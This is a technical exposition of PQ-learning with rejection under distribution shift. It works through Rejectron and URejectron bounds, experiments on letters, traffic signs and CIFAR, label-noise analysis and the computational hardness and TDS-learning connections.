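For a particular class in that group, the dependence on d may still be unclear. Halfspaces in 100 dimensions have a VC dimension of 101, so the lower bound of order √(1/n) and the upper bound of order √(d/n) differ by a factor of about 10, ignoring constants and the logarithm. The exact dependence on d often doesn't matter when studying how much computation PQ-learning requires. Kalai and Kanade, for example, need only that the number of examples is polynomial in d.

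The lower bounds also use a different P and Q for each n. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a bound with fixed distributions as a possible improvement. If P stayed uniform over 40,000 numbers and the training sample grew to 400,000, each number would have only about a 0.005% chance of being missing from the sample, so the learner would almost certainly know f at that number. For any fixed P and Q, the combined error and rejection rate may therefore eventually fall much faster than √(d/n), even though some pair of distributions is hard for each n.

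The number of labeled examples needed can be higher when the correct answer is itself random. *Learning When to Stop* studies a learner that imitates an expert who may choose among several actions at random. Even for a single decision, the learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε³ labeled examples. Ignoring constants, that is 8,000 examples when ε is 5%, compared with 400 for 1/ε².

### How many test inputs a PQ-learner needs

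The PQ lower bound applies even with unlimited test inputs, so it doesn't show how many test inputs the learner needs. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that one could add a term of order 1/m to the bound for m test inputs. A small change to the earlier derivation for learners without test inputs gives such a term.

Now let Q produce x*, the hidden input with a coin-toss label, with probability 1/m instead of always, and otherwise produce an input that every rule in the class labels 0. For large m, x* is missing from the test sample about 37% of the time. Nothing in the data then indicates that x* should be rejected, and the learner mislabels it about half the time, a mistake that adds 1/m to err_Q. The expected error is therefore about 0.18/m, unless the learner rejects much of P. With d hidden inputs, each with probability 1/m under Q and its own coin toss, the expected error becomes about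 0.18·d/m.

A PQ-learner needs at least on the order of d/ε test inputs, while the proof for Rejectron uses on the order of d/ε², up to a logarithmic factor. For d = 10 and ε = 5%, the lower bound is about 37 test inputs, whereas the PQ theorem uses 4.6 million. Much of this gap comes from constants and the logarithm, but the upper bound also grows faster as ε shrinks.

Labeled and unlabeled data have different costs, so some later work counts them separately, including the definition of PQ-learning in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024). *Learning When to Stop* also uses separate counts, but states its main rate for samples of about equal size. For a finite set of N deterministic policies, that rate is √((ln N)/n), up to logarithmic factors, with ln N taking the place of d.

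## Rejecting without labels: URejectron and the letter-recognition experiments

Rejectron uses the training labels only to choose h. It then looks for classifiers that agree with h on the training inputs but disagree with it on many test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also give an unsupervised version, URejectron, which needs no labels. It compares classifiers with each other instead of with h.

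### Searching for pairs

URejectron takes the same input as Rejectron, without the labels. It scores a pair of rules c and c′ in C as Rejectron scores a rule against h:

s_t(c, c′) = (b − Λ·a)/n.

Here a and b count the training inputs and the still-accepted test inputs on which c and c′ differ.

In each round, URejectron finds the pair of rules with the highest score. If that score is at most ε, it stops and returns the set S. Otherwise it removes from S every input on which the two rules differ, and searches again. As with Rejectron, S always contains all the training inputs, and fewer than 1/ε rounds remove any inputs.

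In the earlier run by hand, the training inputs were 2, 4, 6, 8, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and the test inputs were 4, 5, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 16. An interval containing only 5 and an interval from 10 to 12 agree on every training input and differ on six of the eight test inputs, so they score 6/8. URejectron rejects 5, 10, 11 and 12. The remaining test inputs, 4 and 16, are also training inputs, so it stops in round 2.

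### The guarantee and its proof

URejectron's theorem covers the batch model, in which a white-box adversary turns a true test batch z into an altered batch x̃. URejectron uses the same tolerance as Rejectron's batch theorem, ε*, which is of order √(d/n) up to a logarithmic factor.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the training inputs and z, every target f in C and every altered batch x̃ satisfy

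err_x̃ ≤ ε* and rej_z ≤ ε*,

where h is a rule in C that fits the labels f gives to the training inputs.

The proof of the error bound considers the pair (h, f), whose score is the fraction of test inputs that the learner accepts and h gets wrong. URejectron is given neither h nor f, but it checks every pair, so this fraction is at most ε when the algorithm stops, as with Rejectron.

Proving the rejection bound requires counting pairs of classifiers instead of single classifiers. The classifiers in C can label 2n inputs in at most about (2n)ᵈ ways, so a pair can produce at most (2n)^(2d) patterns of disagreement. Over T rounds this gives at most (2n)^(2dT) possible sets S, compared with (2n)^(d(T+1)) for Rejectron. The rest of the proof is the same as for Rejectron.

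The two theorems have identical formulas only because Rejectron's proof replaces T + 1 with the upper bound 2/ε, while URejectron's replaces T with the upper bound 1/ε. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 5%, at most 16 rounds can reject inputs. Using 16 directly gives an upper bound on rej_z of 5.6% for URejectron and 3.0% for Rejectron.

### What the learner gains by ignoring labels

The guarantee holds for every f in C at once, because S doesn't depend on the labels. A hospital could compute S for one batch of scans and use it with separate classifiers for several diseases, provided that C contains the correct rule for each. With Rejectron, the hospital would have to compute a new S for each disease.

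The user can also train h separately, with any procedure that returns a rule in C fitting the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that URejectron also suits problems with more than two classes, which Rejectron can't handle. In that setting h and f are no longer rules in C, so the error bound also requires that some pair of rules in C differ on exactly the inputs where h and f differ.

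### What it costs

URejectron can reject inputs unnecessarily. In the example above, suppose the labels are 1 for the training inputs 8 and 14 and 0 for the rest. Every interval that fits these labels contains 10, 11 and 12 and leaves out 5, so the labels of all the test inputs are certain. Rejectron accepts the whole batch and makes no errors. URejectron doesn't use the labels, so it still rejects six of the eight test inputs. The theorem allows this because it limits rejections only in z, not in the altered batch.

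URejectron also has to solve a harder search problem. Each pair of rules in C defines a disagreement function, which is 1 where the two rules differ and 0 where they agree. Let DIS be the class of these functions. To find the best pair, URejectron builds a data set with Λ copies of each training input, labeled 0, and one copy of each accepted test input, labeled 1. It then needs an ERM for DIS, not just for C. For intervals, DIS consists of all unions of at most two intervals, so the search is still easy, but for most classes DIS is much more complicated than C.

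### Why one halfspace is not enough

URejectron therefore trains a classifier from DIS to tell training inputs from test inputs. Choosing the classifier from C would be simpler, but this can fail, for example when the test inputs form a dense cluster.

Suppose the training inputs form two clumps in the plane, one more than one unit to the left of the origin and the other its reflection through the origin, on the right. The test inputs form a tight cluster at the origin. A halfspace that contains the origin contains at least one of any two opposite points, p and −p, so any halfspace that flags the cluster also flags at least half of the training inputs.

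A pair of halfspaces can isolate the cluster. One labels everything to the right of the vertical line at −½ as 1, and the other does the same for the line at ½. They agree on both clumps and differ only in the strip between the lines, which contains the cluster.

The labels determine whether the learner needs to reject the cluster. If the left clump is labeled 0 and the right clump 1, both halfspaces fit the data and the cluster could have either label. If both clumps are labeled 0, the cluster must also be 0, because a halfspace that labeled it 1 would mislabel half of the training inputs. Rejectron accepts the cluster in the second case, while URejectron rejects it in both.

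### The letter experiment

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified URejectron on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. They chose eight lowercase letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t) that each had more than 10,000 images. They used 7,000 images of each letter for training, 56,000 in all, and set aside 3,000 of each for testing.

They built two test sets of 48,000 images. Half of each consisted of the 24,000 images they had set aside, and the other half differed:

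- **Repeated errors.** For each letter, a simulated adversary took the first image that the trained classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies. Each copy changed the brightness of a single pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 256.
- **Capitals.** The other half consisted of capital versions of the same eight letters. The correct answer for a capital A was still "a".

They ran a single round instead of searching for pairs of classifiers. They trained one classifier to recognize letters and another to tell training images from test images. The second classifier gave each image a score, and they rejected images whose score fell below a threshold. The threshold replaced the weight Λ, and varying it produced a curve of the rejection rate on P against the error rate on the test set. For both tasks they tried a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, and a small neural network.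 On ordinary lowercase letters, the forest misread 3.6% and the network 1.3%.

The plotted error rate is the share of errors among *accepted* test images, so it can differ from err_Q. If the random forest rejected every near-copy and accepted every ordinary letter, the plotted error would be about 3.6%, but err_Q would be 1.8%. If it accepted everything, both would be roughly 52%, because it would misclassify nearly all the near-copies.

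Goldwasser and colleagues report that a suitable threshold gave both a low rejection rate on P and a low error rate on each test set. The rejected images were mostly near-copies or capitals.

### The comparison with SelectiveNet

For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, the abstaining neural network that Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv introduced in 2019. Its user sets a target share of inputs to accept, here 70%.

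| Images | Rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lowercase letters (P) | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Test set with capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Test set with repeated errors | 24.04% | 76.78% |

The 76.78% doesn't fit the test set as described. Near-copies make up half of the set, and SelectiveNet accepted about 76% of the images. Even if it had accepted every near-copy and misread them all, its error rate among accepted images would have been only about 66%. The number may refer to the near-copies alone. Still, the theory predicts this failure for a method that chooses S before it sees the test images.

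SelectiveNet did well on the capitals without using any test images, so that experiment doesn't show that test images are necessary. But SelectiveNet also rejected many lowercase letters. If it rejected them at the same 21% rate in the test set as in P, they made up nearly a quarter of its rejections.

Montasser's thesis adds an experiment that, like the theory, uses two labels. The task is to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. The training images show only the digits 0 to 5, while the test images include all ten digits.

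### What the reviewers said

In the published NeurIPS reviews of Goldwasser and colleagues' paper, two of the three anonymous reviewers were clearly favorable, mainly because of the theory. The third also praised the theory but considered the experiments inadequate and gave the paper a 5.

This reviewer's main complaint was that the paper should have compared the full algorithm with the obvious baseline, a single round with a train-versus-test classifier. The objection seems right. The experiments show that the baseline can work on these images, but they don't test the search for pairs, the repeated rounds or the weight Λ. The theorem doesn't cover the experiments, because it assumes that h belongs to a class C of known VC dimension and that the learner checks every pair in C. In their response, Goldwasser and colleagues left a full evaluation to future work. The reviewer replied that a test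 on toy data would have been easy and kept the score at 5.

The reviewer also thought the repeated errors were too easy to detect. The 24,000 near-copies come from only eight images, so they form eight tight clusters. The reviewer suggested making a harder test set by blending pairs of misclassified images.

One of two other objections about the model was that an adversary who knows h could also learn S and choose inputs inside it. The white-box model already covers this for a single batch. But if the learner keeps using the same S on later inputs, the adversary can look for errors inside it, so the learner has to compute a new S from a new batch.

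The reviewer's other objection was that developers would rarely know their training data was unrepresentative and have inputs from Q, yet not label them. This could happen when privacy rules forbid labeling, but the reviewer's point holds for many ordinary applications. One of the favorable reviewers worried that the learner might reject a large share of Q.

### Small changes to images of traffic signs

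Later tests on deep networks mostly allowed the adversary only small changes to each image. In theory this should make the learner's task easier, because the guarantee covers arbitrary changes.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, tested URejectron on photographs of traffic signs with ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021), the experiment used ten kinds of sign with 10,000 images each, and again only a single round with a train-versus-test classifier. Half the images in each test set were normal, and half were altered to mislead the network.

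URejectron worked as intended against one standard method of altering images. But the train-versus-test classifier failed to detect images altered by another method, which looked almost the same as the originals and caused many errors. Chen and colleagues consider both attacks weak because the changes were designed against a substitute model.

In a third test, the normal images had harmless changes such as slightly higher brightness. The network still classified them correctly, but URejectron rejected them all. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't rule this out. It limits rejections only for inputs from P, and the brightened images come from a different distribution.

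The errors in the second test don't contradict the theorem, because its bound is useless for very flexible networks. If a network can fit any labels on its n training images, its VC dimension is at least n, so ε* is above 100%.

### Combining test inputs with rejection in deep networks

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, tested URejectron against an attack tailored to it, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes). They measured robust accuracy, under which the learner is correct if it gives the right label or rejects an altered image, and wrong if it rejects an unaltered one.

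The table gives results against the strongest attack Palumbo and colleagues tried on each method. Adversarial training means training a network on images altered to mislead it. TADV is an earlier method that trains a new network for each test batch, and TLDR is the method they propose.

| Method | Retrains for each batch | Can reject | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | no | no | 89.7% | 44.8% |
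| Adversarial training with rejection | no | yes | 96.8% | 63.4% |
| TADV | yes | no | 94.3% | 54.1% |
| URejectron | yes | yes | 72.1% | 14.5% |
| TLDR | yes | yes | 97.2% | 73.9% |

URejectron did worse than ordinary adversarial training on both datasets. Its result on CIFAR-10 was little better than the 10% expected from guessing. Palumbo and colleagues chose the rejection threshold that worked best against their attack, and on CIFAR-10 this threshold rejected nothing. Other thresholds gave a robust accuracy near zero.

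TLDR uses the test images differently, training a network to classify the training images correctly and to keep its answers the same when a training or test image changes slightly. It then rejects any image for which a small change would alter the network's answer.

This can work for a geometric reason. Suppose the adversary moves an image x by a distance of at most r, to z, and let m be the point a third of the way from x to z. Suppose also that the network gives the correct answer everywhere within r/3 of m. Since m and z are at most 2r/3 apart, the regions within r/3 of each share a point. If the network gives a single answer throughout the region around z, that answer must therefore be correct. Otherwise, the learner rejects z.

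From this, Palumbo and colleagues derive an error bound of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of √(d/n). The lower bound of √(d/n) doesn't apply because the adversary can only make small changes. However, their theoretical learner is certain to find a classifier that meets its conditions only if some rule in C stays correct under changes of up to 2r. The practical method has no such guarantee.

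With a larger network, TLDR reached 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.1% and 42.7% for the best earlier methods without rejection. These comparisons favor TLDR because its rejections of altered images count as correct. Florian Tramèr proved in 2022 that any classifier can be turned into one that rejects and has the same robust accuracy against changes twice as large, although his construction is too slow to use. Palumbo and colleagues found nearly the same effect in practice. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with rejection scored 56.4%, the same as a network without rejection scored against changes half as large.

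In *Two Heads are Better than One*, an earlier version of the same work, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured how much TLDR gained from rejection and from using the test images in training. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 73.9% with both and 72.5% when training left out the test images. Without rejection it was 51.6%, whether or not training used them. On MNIST, leaving out the test images raised robust accuracy slightly, from 96.7% to 97.5%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from rejection. Seeing the test inputs helped little against small changes, although it is essential against an adversary who repeats a single error.

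TLDR also has to train again for each new batch, which takes up to twice as long as standard adversarial training. Palumbo and colleagues therefore recommend it only for applications that can wait for an answer and collect batches about as large as the training set.

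## When labels are noisy

A single wrong training label can make Rejectron fail at its default weight, Λ = n + 1, as the earlier hand-worked example showed.

The harm from label noise depends on whether the noise is random or systematic. More data can average out random errors, but it doesn't correct systematic ones. If some rare kind of input is always labeled wrong in the training data, additional examples will have the same wrong label.

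### Labels that flip at random

Under Massart noise, each input x has its own probability of receiving the wrong label, and that probability is at most η, where η < 1/2. The target f still belongs to C, and f(x) is the more likely label for every x.

Goldwasser and colleagues handle this by cleaning the labels first:

1. Run the ERM on N extra noisy examples from P to get a classifier g, the denoiser.
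2. Replace the labels of the n ordinary training inputs with the labels that g gives them.
3. Run Rejectron on the relabeled data with its default weight.

If the denoiser g labels all n training inputs correctly, Rejectron's training set is free of label noise and the noiseless guarantee applies. The proof requires g to have an error rate of at most δ/(2n), where δ is the failure probability. For n = 100,000 and δ = 5%, that is one error in four million.

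The denoiser has to reach this accuracy using noisy labels. Where g differs from f, the noisy label contradicts g with probability at least 1 − η and contradicts f with probability at most η. Each percentage point of true error therefore adds at least 1 − 2η percentage points to g's error on noisy labels. To get a true error of δ/(2n), the ERM must come within δ(1 − 2η)/(2n) of the best possible noisy error. By the standard bound for arbitrary noise, coming within α of the best takes on the order of d/α² examples, so N is of order

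dn²/(δ²(1 − 2η)²).

The number of extra labeled examples is polynomial, so the method counts as PQ-learning, but the number is enormous. With d = 10, n = 100,000, δ = 5% and η = 10%, it is about 6 × 10¹³, ignoring constant factors, or 600 million for each ordinary example.

Much of this comes from using a bound meant for arbitrary noise. Suppose g mislabels a fraction p of P. Among N noisy examples, g and f then differ on about pN. The ERM can select g over f only if at least half of the labels on those examples are wrong, which has probability at most about e^(−pN(1−2η)²/2). To rule out all such g, pN(1 − 2η)² has to exceed d, up to a constant and a logarithm. With p = δ/(2n), N is of order dn/(δ(1 − 2η)²), or about 31 million in the example, which is still about 300 times n. The full proof for infinite classes takes more care.

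### One rule for both distributions

Agnostic learning drops the assumption that some rule in C generates the labels. Each input from P or Q comes with a label that may be arbitrary, and an error is an accepted input whose label differs from h's prediction. When P and Q are the same, labels included, the learner can accept every input, and an ERM with enough data has an error rate only slightly above η, the error rate of the best rule in C.

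When P and Q differ, the learner can fail even if each distribution has a good rule of its own. If both produce the same inputs but every training label is 0 and every test label is 1, one interval fits P perfectly and another fits Q perfectly. The learner still fails, just as it does when the labeling law changes between training and use.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that a single rule f in C has an error rate of at most η under both P and Q, though they also allow a separate bound for each distribution. They call their analysis semi-agnostic. The learner needs the value of η to set Λ, while an ordinary agnostic learner doesn't need any information about the best rule's error rate.

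In the batch model, an adversary who knows where f is wrong can also fill the batch with only those inputs, giving f itself an error rate of 100%. For this reason, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* treats the adversarial setting as interesting mainly when labels are noiseless.

### Why the errors grow like √η

Ordinary learning can achieve an error rate of about η. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that PQ-learning cannot guarantee errors and rejections that low, even for a class of VC dimension 1. Each rule in the class assigns the label 1 to a single whole number and 0 to all others.

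Take η = 2%. Under P, each number from 1 to 10 has probability 1%, and the number 11 has the remaining 90%. All training labels are 0. Q is uniform over the numbers from 1 to 10. One of these numbers, x*, is chosen at random and has label 1 in the test data. The other nine have label 0.

The rule that labels only x* as 1 makes no errors under Q. Under P it is wrong only on x*, so its error rate is 1%, which is within the allowed 2%. The learner can't find x*, though, because neither the training data nor the unlabeled test inputs depend on it. For each of the ten numbers, the learner has three options:

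- Rejecting the number adds 1% to rej_P.
- Predicting 0 is wrong with probability 1/10, and the number makes up 1/10 of Q, so this adds 1% to err_Q on average.
- Predicting 1 is wrong with probability 9/10, so this adds 9%.

Each number adds at least 1% to the expected sum of rej_P and err_Q, so that expected sum is at least 10%. This bound holds even if the learner has unlimited data and knows P and the input distribution of Q exactly. The noiseless lower bound, however, shrinks as the training set grows.

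For general η, the construction uses k numbers with probability η/2 each under P. Rejecting all of them costs kη/2 and predicting 0 on all of them costs 1/k. The two are equal at k = √(2/η), where each is √(η/2). Because k has to be a whole number, Goldwasser and colleagues round it down and state the weaker bound

E[rej_P + err_Q] ≥ √(η/8),

which is 5% for η = 2%. The construction uses only half of the allowed noise. Seven numbers with probability 2% each would raise the bound to 14%, since rejecting them all costs 7 × 2% and predicting 0 costs one seventh.

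The image detector could face a similar problem. Suppose annotators have always marked one rare kind of illegal image as harmless, and a spammer sends mostly images of that kind and of nine other rare kinds. The detector must either block all ten kinds or let the illegal one through, because it can't tell which kind is mislabeled. Massart noise excludes this case because it requires the wrong label to appear less than half the time, so more examples would reveal which kind the annotators had mislabeled.

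The training data in this construction also looks clean, because a rule that labels only the number 12 as 1 fits every training label. The learner therefore can't estimate η from how well the best rule in C fits the training data, since the rule that works for both distributions may fit it less well. Someone has to supply η from outside knowledge.

### Lowering the weight

Rejectron can still be used if Λ is much smaller. In the earlier example, the training input 4 had the wrong label and h was the interval containing only 4. With Λ = 2, f, the interval from 10 to 12, scores highest in round 1. Rejectron rejects 4, 10, 11 and 12, leaving the test inputs 5 and 16. The best score in round 2 is 1/8, below the tolerance of 0.25, so Rejectron stops. Its errors on the batch fall from six to zero, but it now rejects one of the eight training inputs.

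In general, a smaller Λ lowers the bound on errors and raises the bound on rejections.

**Errors.** The ERM chose h because it fits the training labels at least as well as f. If f is wrong on a fraction η of the training examples, h is wrong on at most the same fraction, so h and f differ on at most 2η of them. When Rejectron stops, the score of f is at most the tolerance ε. Since each training disagreement costs Λ, h and f can differ on at most a fraction ε + 2Λη of the test batch, counting only accepted inputs. The rule f may itself be wrong on a fraction η of the batch, so the error rate is at most

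ε + 2Λη + η.

With Λ = n + 1, this is far above 100% for any realistic η.

The classifier h always scores 0, so the chosen c_t never scores below 0. Each round therefore removes at least Λ test inputs for every training input on which c_t and h differ. Rejectron can remove at most n test inputs in total, so it rejects at most a fraction 1/Λ of the n training inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend both bounds from the samples to future inputs. For any large enough tolerance ε, each of the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

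err_Q ≤ 8Λη + 2η + Λε² + 3ε

rej_P ≤ 2/Λ + 2ε

Their main agnostic theorem makes a particular choice of tolerance and weight:

ε* = 4·√((d·ln(2n) + ln(48/δ))/n) and Λ = 1/√(8η + ε*²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron then satisfies

err_Q ≤ 2√(2η) + 2η + 4ε* and rej_P ≤ 4√(2η) + 4ε*.

More data reduces only the terms with ε*. The others are of order √η, which the lower bound shows is the right order.

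### How loose the constants are

For η = 2% and unlimited data, the theorem sets Λ to 2.5 and bounds err_Q by 44% and rej_P by 80%. The upper bound on their sum is therefore 124%, while the lower bound is 5%, or 14% with the improved construction. A trivial learner that rejects everything has a sum of 100%, which is better than the theorem guarantees. The theorem's upper bound on the sum falls below 100% only when η is below about 1.3%.

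Limited data loosens the bounds further. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 5%, the term 4ε* is 57%, so both bounds would be 57% even without label noise, compared with 20% for errors and 10% for rejections in the noiseless theorem.

Most of the looseness comes from going from samples to distributions. The proof allows the error rate of f on the training sample to be twice its rate under P, and the error rate of h under Q to be twice its rate on the batch. Together these two factors turn 2Λη into 8Λη. Another factor of two turns a rejection rate of 1/Λ into 2/Λ. Such factors simplify the bounds for small samples. They are unnecessary with unlimited data, because the sample rates approach the true ones, provided that the tolerance shrinks slowly as n grows.

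Without them, Rejectron's bounds for unlimited data are 2Λη + η on errors and 1/Λ on rejections. With η = 2% and Λ = 5, these are 22% and 20%. They add up to 42%, about a third of the theorem's bound for the same algorithm.

### The joint error and the rejection budget

Later papers instead describe the noise with the joint optimal error λ, the smallest sum of errors under P and Q that any single rule in C achieves. If some rule in C has an error rate of at most 2% under each distribution, λ is at most 4%. The user chooses a rejection budget ρ, the largest rej_P allowed, and the theorems bound the error in terms of λ and ρ.

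*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* gives a learner with a rejection rate of at most ρ and an error of order λ/ρ, plus a term ε that shrinks with more data and computation. The factor 1/ρ arises for the same reason as it did for the ideal set S*. With ρ in place of ε, S* accepts only inputs that are at most 1/ρ times as common under Q as under P. The learner can't find S*, but it enforces a weaker version of this condition.

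A small change to the lower-bound construction gives the limit of order λ/ρ that Klivans and colleagues note. Let P give probability λ to each of 2ρ/λ numbers, and let Q be uniform over them, with one secret positive as before. Within its budget, the learner can reject at most half of the numbers. The secret positive is among the numbers it doesn't reject at least half the time, and missing it adds λ/(2ρ) to the error. The expected error is therefore at least λ/(4ρ), or 5% for λ = 4% and ρ = 20%.

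A user who knows λ can choose ρ = √λ, which makes errors and rejections both of order √λ. For λ = 4%, this gives ρ = 20%. However, in the 2024 proof, the step that filters the test inputs alone contributes a factor of 400/ρ, so the bound is far above 100% with these numbers. The theorem still establishes how the error scales with λ and ρ.

### Separating training noise from test noise

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* removes the large constant and splits λ in two. Take the rule f that achieves the joint optimal error. Its error rate under P is λ_train and its error rate under Q is λ_test, so λ = λ_train + λ_test. (If several rules tie, f is the one with the smallest error under P.) Let e be the smallest error rate that any rule in C has under P. The paper's learner rejects at most a fraction ρ of P and satisfies

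err_Q ≤ λ_test + (λ_train + e)/ρ + ε.

The learned classifier h has an error rate of about e under P, and f has an error rate of λ_train, so they disagree on at most about λ_train + e of P. Moving to Q multiplies this disagreement by up to 1/ρ. The errors of f under Q add λ_test, which is not multiplied because it is already a rate under Q. Noise in the test labels is therefore much less harmful than noise in the training labels.

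In the example, suppose λ_train and λ_test are both 2% and ρ is 20%. Then e lies between zero and 2%, since the best rule for P alone can't be worse than f. If e is 2%, the bound is 2% + 4%/0.2 = 22%. If some rule fits the training distribution perfectly, e is zero and the bound is 2% + 2%/0.2 = 12%. The table compares the guarantees for unlimited data, leaving out ε.

| Guarantee | err_Q at most | rej_P at most |
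|---|---|---|
| Rejectron, 2020 theorem | 44% | 80% |
| Rejectron, Λ = 5, without the extra factors of two | 12% to 22% | 20% |
| *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* | a large constant × 20% | 20% |
| *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* | 12% to 22% | 20% |

The second and fourth rows agree because their formulas are the same. In Rejectron's error argument, h and f differ on at most a λ_train + e fraction of P, rather than 2η, because the ERM finds a rule with error close to e. With Λ = 1/ρ, the bound becomes λ_test + (λ_train + e)/ρ.

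### What the extra assumptions provide

The 2026 guarantee requires two assumptions that Rejectron's doesn't. The training distribution P must be hypercontractive, a condition that limits how often low-degree polynomials take extreme values. All log-concave distributions, including Gaussians, satisfy it, as do all product distributions over strings of bits. The class C must also have low-degree sandwiching polynomials under P, meaning that each rule in C lies between two such polynomials with a small average gap between them. The 2024 paper needs the average *squared* gap to be small, a stronger requirement, and also limits the size of the polynomials' coefficients.

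These assumptions don't account for the improvement from 44% and 80% to 22% and 20%, because Rejectron can achieve the same bounds for any P and any class of finite VC dimension. They provide a way to compute the classifier and the set S without an exact ERM. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* describes its dependence on λ_train, λ_test and e as the sharpest known, and it does improve on the 2024 paper, since both avoid the ERM.

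Klivans and colleagues obtain a bound of order λ/ρ differently, without assumptions on P, by converting a TDS learner into a PQ-learner. The TDS learner may reject the whole test distribution, but if it accepts, its error is at most a constant times λ. This requires such a TDS learner to exist, and the resulting bound holds only up to a constant factor.

Choosing the budget ρ directly also removes the need to know η, and the bound on err_Q holds whatever λ is. But λ depends on the test labels, so the user can't calculate the bound. In the example with ten numbers, the training data would look just as clean if x* were labeled 0 in the test data, so a learner that predicted 0 on all ten couldn't tell whether its error rate was zero or 10%.

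## How hard PQ-learning is to compute

Rejectron needs a moderate amount of data and about 1/ε calls to the ERM, so it runs in polynomial time whenever the ERM does. But the ERM has to find the rule with the fewest errors, which is NP-hard for some very simple classes. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems that no one knows how to solve that quickly.

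### Worked derivation: Rejectron's search can be NP-hard

Suppose each input is a string of v bits and each rule in C is a conjunction, which picks some of the bits and outputs 1 only if all of them are 1. Conjunctions are easy to learn when P and Q are the same, because the learner can pick every bit that is 1 in all the positive examples.

Now let each bit stand for one of v people, some of whom are enemies. Each pair of enemies gives a training input with 0 for those two people and 1 for everyone else. Each person gives a test input with 0 for that person and 1 for everyone else. All the training labels are 0, and h is the conjunction of all v bits, which labels every training and test input 0.

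In round 1, Rejectron looks for a conjunction that agrees with h on the training inputs and differs from it on as many test inputs as possible. To agree on the training inputs, the conjunction must use at least one bit from each pair of enemies, so no two people whose bits it leaves out are enemies. The conjunction differs from h on exactly these people's test inputs, so the best conjunction leaves out the largest group with no enemies in it. Finding this group is a classic NP-hard problem, and even finding one a tenth as large is NP-hard.

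This shows that Rejectron's own search is hard, but another algorithm might choose what to reject in an easier way.

### Between ordinary learning and learning with noise

Kalai and Kanade proved in 2021 that PQ-learning is computationally equivalent to reliable agnostic learning, so a polynomial-time algorithm for either gives one for the other. In reliable agnostic learning, P and Q are the same but the labels may be arbitrary. The learner must make almost no errors of one kind, such as false positives, and only slightly more of the other kind than the best rule in C with no false positives. PQ-learning is probably easier than the ERM's task. For example, learning parities, which output 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1, is thought to be so hard with noisy labels that some cryptographic systems rely on that difficulty. But a PQ-learner for parities can reject every input whose label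 doesn't follow from the training data by linear algebra. PQ-learning is probably still harder than ordinary learning, because PQ-learning conjunctions is at least as hard as PAC learning DNF formulas, which output 1 if at least one of several conjunctions does. Leslie Valiant posed that problem in 1984, and no one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

### Rejecting the whole test distribution

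In 2024, Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan introduced a less demanding model, testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning). A TDS learner receives the same data as a PQ-learner but makes a single decision about Q. It either rejects Q entirely or accepts it and returns a classifier h that answers on every input. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

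- If it accepts, h has an error rate of at most ε on Q.
- If Q equals P, it accepts.

The learner may reject whenever Q differs from P at all, even if the difference is harmless.

Any PQ-learner can be turned into a TDS learner. Suppose the PQ-learner guarantees that err_Q and rej_P are both at most ε. We estimate rej_Q from spare test inputs and accept Q if the estimate is at most 2ε. If P and Q are equal, rej_Q equals rej_P, so we accept. If we accept, the fraction of all test inputs that h gets wrong is at most err_Q + rej_Q, or about 3ε.

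In May 2026, Klivans and colleagues proved the reverse for TDS learners that work for every P. Any such learner that runs in polynomial time can be converted into a polynomial-time PQ-learner for the same class. This seems surprising, because a TDS learner that rejects Q doesn't indicate which inputs are responsible.

### From one rejection to a weak distinguisher

The conversion starts by running the TDS learner on P and Q. If the TDS learner accepts, the PQ-learner can use its classifier and reject no inputs. If the TDS learner rejects, it has detected a difference between P and Q, but only from a whole batch of test inputs, and the PQ-learner has to decide about each input separately.

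Suppose the TDS learner uses 1,000 test inputs. It rejects at most 1% of the time when the inputs come from P and at least 2% of the time when they come from Q. Start with a batch from P and replace its inputs one at a time with inputs from Q. Over the 1,000 replacements, the probability of rejection rises by at least one percentage point, so at least one replacement raises it by 0.001 percentage points or more.

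If we fix the training set and the other 999 test inputs at suitable values, the TDS learner's decision depends only on the remaining input, and it rejects slightly more often when that input comes from Q. The learner is then a weak distinguisher, meaning that it tells inputs from P and Q apart slightly better than guessing. With m test inputs, its advantage over guessing is of order 1/m.

### Why ordinary boosting fails

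Boosting combines many weak predictors into a strong one. In each round, AdaBoost, the best-known method, gives more weight to the inputs that earlier predictors got wrong and trains a new predictor on the reweighted data. Boosting here would mean running the TDS learner on altered distributions P′ and Q′.

If the TDS learner rejects Q′, it provides another weak distinguisher and boosting can continue. If it accepts, it returns a classifier that is accurate on Q′ but may be very inaccurate on Q, and boosting has no new distinguisher.

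Klivans and colleagues avoid this by dividing the input space into regions instead of reweighting it. If the TDS learner accepts when P and Q are both restricted to some region, its classifier is accurate on inputs from Q there. The PQ-learner can keep this classifier for the region and continue dividing the rest.

### Three kinds of region

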